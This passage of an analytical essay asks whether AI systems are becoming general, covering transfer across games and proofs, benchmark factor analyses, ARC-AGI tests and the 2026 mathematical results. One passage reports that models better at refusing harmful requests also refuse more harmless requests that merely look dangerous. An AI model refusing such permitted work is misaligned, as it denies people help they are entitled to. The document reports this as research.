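The usual statistical method, *factor analysis*, looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the pattern of scores. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for predicting AI performance, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities in which models differ, so it misses any that all models have or all lack. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task requires, and checks whether a model's ability profile predicts its results on tasks left out of the analysis.

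### Generality without acceleration

The first five observations in the table concern generality. Only the rate of improvement bears on acceleration, and a system can become much more general without speeding up. Suppose researchers test successive versions of three systems every year on the same 1,000 kinds of task. The numbers, again invented, show how many kinds each version can do:

| Year | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |
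|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 400 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 250 |
| 3 | 550 | 700 | 450 |
| 4 | 700 | 750 | 850 |

By the end, all three systems can do at least seven times as many kinds of task as at the start. In year 3, the slowing system has the widest range and the accelerating one the narrowest. A system can also accelerate without widening its range, since a chess program could improve faster every year and still play only chess.

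Changes in how developers prepare models can be mistaken for progress. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models on a general knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those made after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 percentage points on the knowledge test and 19 on the mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same practice on similar questions, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

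They call the cause *training on the test task*, and distinguish it from leaking the answers. Teaching a model to handle multiple-choice questions, for example, is legitimate. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which suggests that the models had learned the format rather than memorised answers. If more companies start training this way in a given year, scores will rise faster that year even if the underlying ability doesn't. Researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same practice, but only if they can retrain the models.

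The scale can also mislead. Scores on a fixed test must level off near 100%, so progress will seem to slow however fast ability is growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together, on one scale that extends beyond any single test. This method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. That could make the latest models look too capable and create an apparent speed-up at the end of the curve. The ADeLe Team adds that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are included. A careful study would repeat the calculation with different sets of benchmarks and check whether the speed-up still appeared at the same point.

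### What each side should accept beforehand

People on either side can explain away almost any result after seeing it. Chollet cites a complaint by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet rejects the complaint and credits the intelligence to the programmers. But no result can prove critics wrong if they never say what would change their minds.

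Those who hold the tool reading should therefore agree in advance that one unmodified system doing well on several new kinds of task would be evidence of generality, even if the system made some foolish mistakes or researchers later worked out how it succeeded. Those who hold the trend reading should agree that another record at a single task is not by itself evidence for their view, that failure on fair new tasks is evidence against it, and that success on a wider range of tasks is not evidence of acceleration.

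Both sides also need to agree on how many kinds of task are enough, which people to compare the system with, and what it may cost. They should write down their probabilities before the test, because a sceptic who gives success on new tasks a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 cuts the likelihood ratio from six to two. A sceptic can reasonably choose 0.3 beforehand, but switching to it after the system has passed is much less convincing.

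Zhu set out four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds before the analysis. One threshold required that adjusting for release date produce a drop of at least 15 percentage points in a measure of how far a single factor dominated the scores. The measure fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the test had failed.

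## Does mastery of one task carry over to others?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Many others at the time also expected chess to require general intelligence, because every human champion could hold a conversation and find their way around.

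Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on chips that IBM's engineers had designed to generate chess moves and score positions. With them it examined about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster helped the engineers adjust the scoring. But circuitry for scoring a king's safety is useless for poker, and Deep Blue would have needed new chips and new scoring rules even to play checkers, which uses the same board.

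The idea of searching through moves and replies did carry over between games. Programmers had used it since the 1950s, and the programs that beat the human champions at checkers and Othello relied on it too. But each team wrote its own program. *Transfer* means using what was learned on one task to do another. When a researcher reads a paper on chess and then writes a checkers program, the researcher, not the chess program, has transferred something.

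### The first-step fallacy

People often describe success at one task as a first step towards general AI. Mitchell gives three examples: admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM presented its quiz program Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that all work on computer intelligence lies on one continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart illustrated the same mistake with a monkey that climbs a tree to reach the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum.

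In 2021 Mitchell made the same criticism of *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers. These networks often learned shortcuts, meaning statistical associations in the training data that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons and failed when the data changed. Mitchell thought even the word "learning" was misleading, because we expect people who have learned something to be able to use it in other contexts. Getting machines to do this was still an open problem, studied in a subfield of AI called *transfer learning*.

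AI can now do some, but not all, of the things Mitchell listed as failures. She was right that carmakers had missed their promise of self-driving cars by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but engineers built them specifically to drive, so they are not evidence that narrow systems turn into general ones. Household robots are still rare. Conversational companions, which she also listed as harder than expected, are now ordinary products. They are stronger evidence against her view than the taxis are, because the model that chats about a bad day at work can also explain a contract. In charades, a model that interprets images can try to guess what somebody is acting out, but taking a turn at acting requires a body or a convincing video of one.

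The three "first steps" also turned out differently. Deep Blue only ever played chess. IBM tried to make Watson into a medical adviser and sold much of its health business in 2022. GPT-3 already differed from the other two systems in 2020, because one trained network did several kinds of task, and people now use its successors for programming, law and mathematics. Mitchell's warning still applies to anyone who assumes the continuum exists, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

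### A new program for every game

Programmers used different algorithms for chess, Go, poker and backgammon, so progress in one game did little for the others. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion level, and backgammon programs took about two. Only a few abilities went from subhuman to superhuman within years, mostly easy or narrow ones such as arithmetic. Grace concluded that combining many skills that each improved slowly and at different times probably wouldn't make general performance improve much faster than the separate skills did.

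Even within poker, little carried over from one program to the next. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* follows these programs from 1983 to 2019. Loki (1997) estimated the chance that its hand was the best and assumed that its opponents always made the best decision. PsOpti (2002) approximated a strategy designed not to lose, but a strong player beat it by exploiting its inability to adapt to its opponent. Polaris (2007) used *counterfactual regret minimization*, in which a program goes through simplified versions of the game many times and calculates how much better it would have done at each decision by choosing differently.

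In 2015 a program called Cepheus used a faster version of this method to solve limit hold 'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. It could not play the no-limit game. For that game, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico, which roughly tied with professionals, and then Libratus, which beat four of them in 2017. The approach behind these two-player programs did not work with six players, so another program, Pluribus, looked a limited number of moves ahead instead. Changing the betting rule or adding players therefore required a new program. The researchers reused regret minimization in each one, as their predecessors had reused search.

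By this account, limit hold 'em took 18 years to go from better-than-average play to superhuman play. Image classification improved faster. The winning program in the yearly ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28% in 2010, and a Microsoft system reached 4.94% in February 2015, just below the 5.1% reported for people. Neural networks had become the dominant method by then, and they needed much less design for each kind of object, but a network that classified photographs still did nothing else.

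Grace saw one reason why general AI might improve faster than chess programs. Doubling the hardware gained a chess program only 30 to 60 Elo points, whereas doubling the size of a human brain would gain about 300, by a very rough calculation. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is a change of about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so that change corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace equated this with about 300 Elo points, but called each of the correlations problematic. If the calculation is even roughly right, a machine that worked as brains do could move through the range of human ability quickly, but the calculation doesn't directly apply to machines that work differently.

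### From AlphaGo to language models

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and its designers also used facts about Go. For example, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means, so each position can serve as eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind dropped both the human games and this trick when it built AlphaZero in 2017, so the same algorithm could learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules. But each game still needed its own network, so the skill learned in one game did not carry over to the others.

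AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, was more specialised. DeepMind designed its network for proteins and trained it on known structures. It also worked on proteins whose structures nobody had determined, which is why it is so useful to biologists, but its skill did not carry over to other kinds of problem.

Language models differ from all of these because the same trained network does many tasks. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It uses the same parameters to answer a question about a contract as it does to answer one about a broken program.

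| System | Does the program carry over to other tasks? | Does the learned skill carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | the idea of search does, most of the machine doesn't | it had learned very little |
| AlphaGo | only after engineers remove what is specific to Go | no |
| AlphaZero | yes, to other board games | no, each game needs its own network |
| AlphaFold | only in part, since the network's design suits proteins | to new proteins, but not to other subjects |
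| Language models | yes | at least to tasks close to those in training |

Language models are higher than Deep Blue on Narayanan and Kapoor's *ladder of generality*, on which each rung reduces the effort a new task takes. Deep Blue grew out of a student project that began in 1985, and developing it for one task took about twelve years. People can often get a language model to do a new task by writing a sentence.

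Less effort per task doesn't prove that skills transfer, however, because a model that writes a good letter to a landlord may have trained on thousands of similar letters. Better evidence comes from tasks that the developers could not have prepared the model for. Unsolved mathematical problems come close to meeting this condition, as do games that nobody outside the test has seen.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

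OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and reports unprecedented results on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". This description fits a general model that is very good at mathematics better than a system built for fluid equations. Copies of the model worked as *agents*, programs that carry out a task over many steps. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once.

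OpenAI's researchers directed the effort throughout. They chose the problems and gave different versions of each to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove that fluids always behave smoothly while others tried to prove that they don't. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. During the run they also replaced the model with a version that had received more training. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers' work was similar to that of a laboratory head, who chooses projects, moves staff and makes sure that teams share results. They supplied much less of the mathematics than Deep Blue's engineers had supplied of the chess.

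In the same run, the solution to one problem also clearly helped with another. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that such a fluid can develop infinite speeds even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. So the agents could use a result from one problem on a harder one, but people saw that it could help and supplied it. The two problems are also closely related, and mathematicians often work on them together.

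The agents also built on human mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they drew on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed an unusual way of constructing fluids that break down. The two mathematicians stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions, or "layers", so that the combination was not well-behaved. But the outside force needed to drive the combined fluid was too irregular for the Millennium Prize, which requires a smooth one. The AI supplied the missing step. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician following the same broad approach, said "almost nobody" else was working on it.

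It therefore matters how the agents came to the approach. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a solution, which turned out to concern Buckmaster's work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release. At the time, it said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Later in September, Live Science reported OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Even if the agents found the approach in published papers, they had to recognise its value and finish it, which is much more than looking up an answer but less than inventing the method from scratch.

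Two companies published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the *determinant* is *ad − bc* and the *permanent* is *ad + bc*. For larger tables, there are quick ways to calculate the determinant, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no quick way exists for the permanent.

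Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power *n^k* = exp(*k* log *n*), because (log *n*)^(4/3) grows faster than log *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound but still settles the conjecture.

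NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic credits its proof to an "internal research Claude model". Claude is Anthropic's family of general models. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, the model also wrote the accompanying paper and the Lean version, and OpenAI's proof took a different approach. Anthropic published the 70 pages before any mathematician had checked them, so people contributed little to the final text. These accounts describe the finished proof but not the search for it, so how much people directed the work is less clear than for Navier–Stokes.

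Humans had an even smaller known part in the result on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. In December an internal Anthropic model found an operator that doesn't. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude signed the five-page paper, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. We don't know how much prompting or failed work came before the paper.

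People contributed more to some of the other results. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) built its own research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the complete proof came on the third day, and that a person at PSI built the system, revised the paper and took responsibility for it. Part of that result may therefore be due to PSI's system rather than the model inside it.

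OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The proof needed a fast method, which OpenAI published in October, and an argument that no method could be faster, which it added in November. These are quite different tasks, because someone who finds a method only has to show that it works, whereas the second argument has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any such limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

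None of the accounts describes a system built for one branch of mathematics. The results concern fluids, prime numbers, infinite-dimensional spaces and the limits of computing, and most mathematicians would struggle to follow a proof in more than one or two of these areas. EQP, the program that settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, worked only with equations of a particular logical form. A collection of programs this narrow would not explain the results of 2026 well. The models must have applied what they learned from earlier mathematics to problems whose solutions weren't in the training data.

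It is harder to judge how far this extends beyond mathematics, because a proof checker can test models' practice answers exactly, and most subjects have no equivalent. Infobae mentions Anthropic's October report that Claude had designed quantum circuits better than the best published ones with almost no human help, and that one of them cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12. But a computer can also check many properties of a circuit exactly, so this example extends the success to another subject without showing that models can do as well where exact tests are unavailable.

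### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure transfer with tasks that are unfamiliar but easy for people. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles than the first, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The improvement may reflect heavy training on similar puzzles, which ARC Prize already suspected.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games without instructions, make that explanation less likely. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on another, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its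 Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The second setup used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models but left the trained network unchanged. The extra 29.7 percentage points therefore came from combining the model with the new harness, and they put OpenAI's model ahead of Claude, which had done better on the standard setup.

Whether the 100% is evidence of transfer depends on what the adaptation contained. If it only let the model keep notes in the form it had used during training, then the standard setup had kept the model from using an ability it already had. If the adaptation also included advice on exploring a game or working out its goal, people had supplied part of the skill that the test was meant to measure. The 70.3% has less of this problem, so it is the safer figure to use here. It is also the figure to compare with Claude's 79%.

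Skills that developers added one game at a time can't easily explain even the lower figure, because the test includes private games that differ in kind from the public ones. But developers had eight months to study the public games and train models on invented ones, so they could have taught the models general habits that help in such games, such as trying each control and noting what changes. This would be transfer from a type of game the developers had seen to new games of that type. In Chollet's terms, it looks more like broad generalization than extreme generalization.

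Success at these games also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's opinion, and a model's usefulness also depends on its reliability and how it behaves with users. Still, Astra had a perfect score on the games and he found it worse than its predecessors at ordinary work, which suggests that being able to adapt to an unfamiliar game isn't enough for everything else.

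### Should we measure adaptation instead?

Some researchers with high hopes for AI think it is a mistake to ask whether AI is becoming general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose a different goal. They define *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They propose measuring progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it has.

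Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that human intelligence isn't general. Like Moravec, they hold that evolution fitted us for survival, and they add that we can't perceive our own blind spots. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen isn't good at chess, only better than other people, because humans as a species are bad at it. It is no longer hard to write a program that would beat any human player.

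Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it doesn't rule out general capability in the sense of doing many different tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of incredible things. A machine that could do the same would be just as important whether or not people called it general.

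Their case for specialised machines starts from the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at them, as AlphaFold did with proteins. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to separate systems.

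The argument from limited resources assumes that training on one task does nothing for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist spends 100 units of training on one task and a generalist spreads 100 units evenly over ten. If nothing carries over, the generalist has 10 units' worth of training on each task. If a unit spent on any other task is worth half a unit on this one, it has 10 + 90 × ½ = 55. With *N* tasks and a carry-over of *t*, the amount is

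100/*N* + *t*(100 − 100/*N*)

and as *N* grows this approaches 100*t*. It falls to zero only if *t* is zero. So the generalist's prospects depend on how much carries over, which is the very point in dispute.

The specialist is still ahead in this example, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. In practice, though, the generalist may have a larger budget, because a company can spend far more on a model it will sell for a thousand purposes than on one it will sell for a single purpose. No Free Lunch doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern, while the tasks people care about may have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can also cause *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another.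 In the formula above, *t* would then be negative.

They also point to models that send each input to only some of their parameters, which they regard as specialisation inside a system that looks general. But such a model usually chooses parameters for each fragment of text, rather than for a whole task such as chess or law. Two unrelated tasks can use many of the same parameters, and every input passes through some parts of the model. This design therefore doesn't show whether the model's skills are separate.

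Goldfeder and colleagues also expect language models to fail at long tasks. They rely on LeCun's argument that errors build up as these models produce text one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* fragments in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 10,000 fragments would have less than one chance in 20,000 of being free of mistakes.

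The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens and still arrived at a correct proof, so the formula can't show that language models are unable to do long tasks. It assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, but the agents could run code, compare results and abandon arguments that failed, and most of what they wrote never became part of the proof. The formula may still be a fair warning about tasks in which mistakes go unnoticed.

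Measuring adaptation has an advantage over measuring breadth, because nobody can list everything a system might do. ARC-AGI-3 already does something close to this by counting the actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. Goldfeder and colleagues hold a view close to Chollet's, but they don't want human performance as the standard. A system that learned in a minute to predict the shapes of proteins would be impressive even though there is no human score to compare it with.

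"Speed" needs a more exact definition, however. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, far faster than any child, but it played more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. It would therefore rank well below the child if speed were measured by the number of games played. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks are useful enough to include, so the problem of choosing tasks, which affects every benchmark, would remain. A single figure for speed would have to be an average over those tasks, which could hide large differences between them. For example, a machine might need ten tries to learn an unfamiliar game and ten thousand to learn to fold a towel.

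## Do a system's abilities rise and fall together?

An average is a fair summary of a system only if the system's abilities rise and fall together. Ordinary tools improve separately, so a potter who makes a better cup hasn't made a better wheel. If AI systems are collections of separate tools, we shouldn't be able to predict how well a system does one task from how well it does others. If they have some general capability, a system that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually beat them at programming and reading too.

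Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. He proposed that a single *general factor*, called *g*, explains this pattern. Statistically, a general factor is one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers can look for such a factor in AI by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

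### How to detect a shared factor

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and negative if high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Suppose five machines each score 100 at a different one of five tasks and 0 at the other four. The correlation between any two tasks is then −0.25, because a machine that succeeds at one always fails at the other.

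*Principal component analysis* summarises many correlations at once. The first principal component is the weighted total of the test scores that varies most across test takers, and its *share* is the fraction of all the variation in the scores that it accounts for. The second component does the same for the remaining variation, and so on.

The share is easy to work out when every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, as long as *r* isn't negative. First rescale the scores so that each of the *K* tests has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance *K*. The best total then gives every test the same weight, 1/√*K*, and its variance is

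(1/*K*) × [*K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*] = 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*

Dividing by the total variance gives the share:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five unrelated tests, the share is still 20%, because each test accounts for a fifth of the variation by itself. With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, it is 77%. As the number of tests grows, the share approaches the correlation itself. A share of 60% therefore indicates a higher correlation with twelve tests than with four.

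Small samples also produce correlations by chance. To allow for this, researchers use *parallel analysis*, which repeats the calculation on shuffled or random scores and keeps a component only if it is larger than chance usually produces. Some researchers prefer factor analysis to principal components. Factor analysis counts only the variation that the tests have in common, so it usually gives a somewhat lower share.

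### Strong correlations among language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses scores from a public leaderboard of language models. Removing near-duplicates reduced the 3,862 entries to 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. In people, the mean correlation is usually between 0.45 and 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

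The models' factor may be stronger partly because their scores are less noisy. People get tired and distracted, while a model can answer 10,000 questions without either problem. The models' tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, and none involved spatial reasoning. Neither reason seems to explain the whole difference. The models' mean correlation was still 0.63 on the six shortest tests, and even purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

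More recent models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In August 2026, Zhu reported that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation on twelve benchmarks. This analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of how much it reasons before answering. Four of the benchmarks were *economic*, meaning that they imitate paid work or ask a model to carry out a task with many steps. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Both analyses used data from the leaderboard operator Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

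| Source | Test takers | Tests | Share of the first factor or component | Share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |

The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of programming, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a predictor of its rank on a programming test as of its rank on another mathematics test.

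Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks. The first component accounted for only about half the variation, but it was by far the largest, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases.

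A shared factor doesn't appear in every set of scores. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. But safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing, such as bias, often barely agreed. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely looked dangerous. So the method can reveal traits that are unrelated or opposed. This is only a partial check, though, because how often a model refuses depends more on its developer's choices than on its skill.

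Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method affects the correlations. Benchmarks graded by another language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. This matters for results such as those in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which reports that a single factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation in creativity scores across 83 models and six domains. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of *fluid reasoning*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On the tests graded by AI judges, it accounted for 85.5% of the variation. That result could reflect either real creativity or a writing style that AI judges score highly in every domain.

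### Does everything just improve with time?

Unrelated things can also correlate because they all improve over the years. Suppose we treated each year since 1990 as a test taker and scored it on the quality of its best camera, solar panel and hard disk. Later years would score higher on all three, and the first component would account for nearly all the variation, even though a camera and a solar panel have no ability in common.

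According to Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, comparing AI models from different years inflates correlations in the same way. One of the tests in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and GPT-2 XL would score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on nearly any benchmark.

In April 2026 Krakauer corrected for release date, as Zhu later did, using a straight line to estimate the expected score on each benchmark. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on the five benchmarks. After the correction, the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, down from 90% before the correction. A component that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark therefore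 tended to do so on the others.

Correcting for time with a straight line may not remove its whole effect. Krakauer found that S-shaped curves fitted the best scores on three of the five benchmarks better than straight lines. If several abilities sped up or levelled off in the same year, some of that shared movement would remain after the correction and look like a general factor.

Zhu applied the correction to the larger sample, using factor analysis. The first factor's share of the tests' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still supported only a single factor. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu counted each model once instead of every setting separately, the fall was 24.1 points. We can therefore be fairly confident that release date doesn't explain all of the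 factor, but not about how much it does explain.

Size is another possible cause. Companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one is usually better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Zhu reports that accounting for size lowered the mean correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48 in Kearns's data on openly available models. That is a substantial drop, but the remaining correlation is about as high as the one usually found in people.

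Network size is a distortion for Kearns, who wants to measure abilities separately from it. But the effect of size is also evidence about whether AI systems are like cups and wheels, since making a cup bigger doesn't improve any wheel. If enlarging one network improves its mathematics, reading and programming together, those tasks draw on something in common. A sceptic can answer that larger models usually train on more text as well, so they may have learned more separate skills.

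### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then developers had begun to release reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks companies had all been taking the same approach, using bigger networks and more text, and then began to specialise.

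The 64% figure is too uncertain to support this. With four benchmarks and seven models, one in twenty sets of shuffled scores gives a first component that explains more than 64% of the variance, and with only four models this would happen even more often. Krakauer accepts that the last group is too small to test and calls the result provisional.

A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is somewhat stronger. In it, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this fall to specialisation, because time can hardly matter among models that came out within six months of one another. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so time could have inflated its figure more. Some of the best models also scored close to full marks on the older tests. When most scores on a test are above 90%, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise, which lowers the correlations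 even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

Seven of the ten correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the first component were negative, which Krakauer takes as a further sign of specialisation, with models gaining some abilities at the expense of others. However, removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model's scores as deviations from roughly that model's own average. These deviations must add up to about zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five benchmarks, this alone gives a mean correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated positively, and so did scores on school arithmetic and writing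 short programs.

Larger samples suggest that the factor persisted after reasoning models arrived. Desai and colleagues split their models into 27 from before October 2024 and 26 from after, and their main findings held in both groups. Zhu's data come from July 2026, nearly two years after o1 appeared, and still have one dominant factor, though it may have weakened somewhat.

### One ability, or many that improve together?

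A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, half of what each one uses, so their correlation will be about 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component will account for about 54% of the variance in scores, slightly more than psychologists usually find in people.

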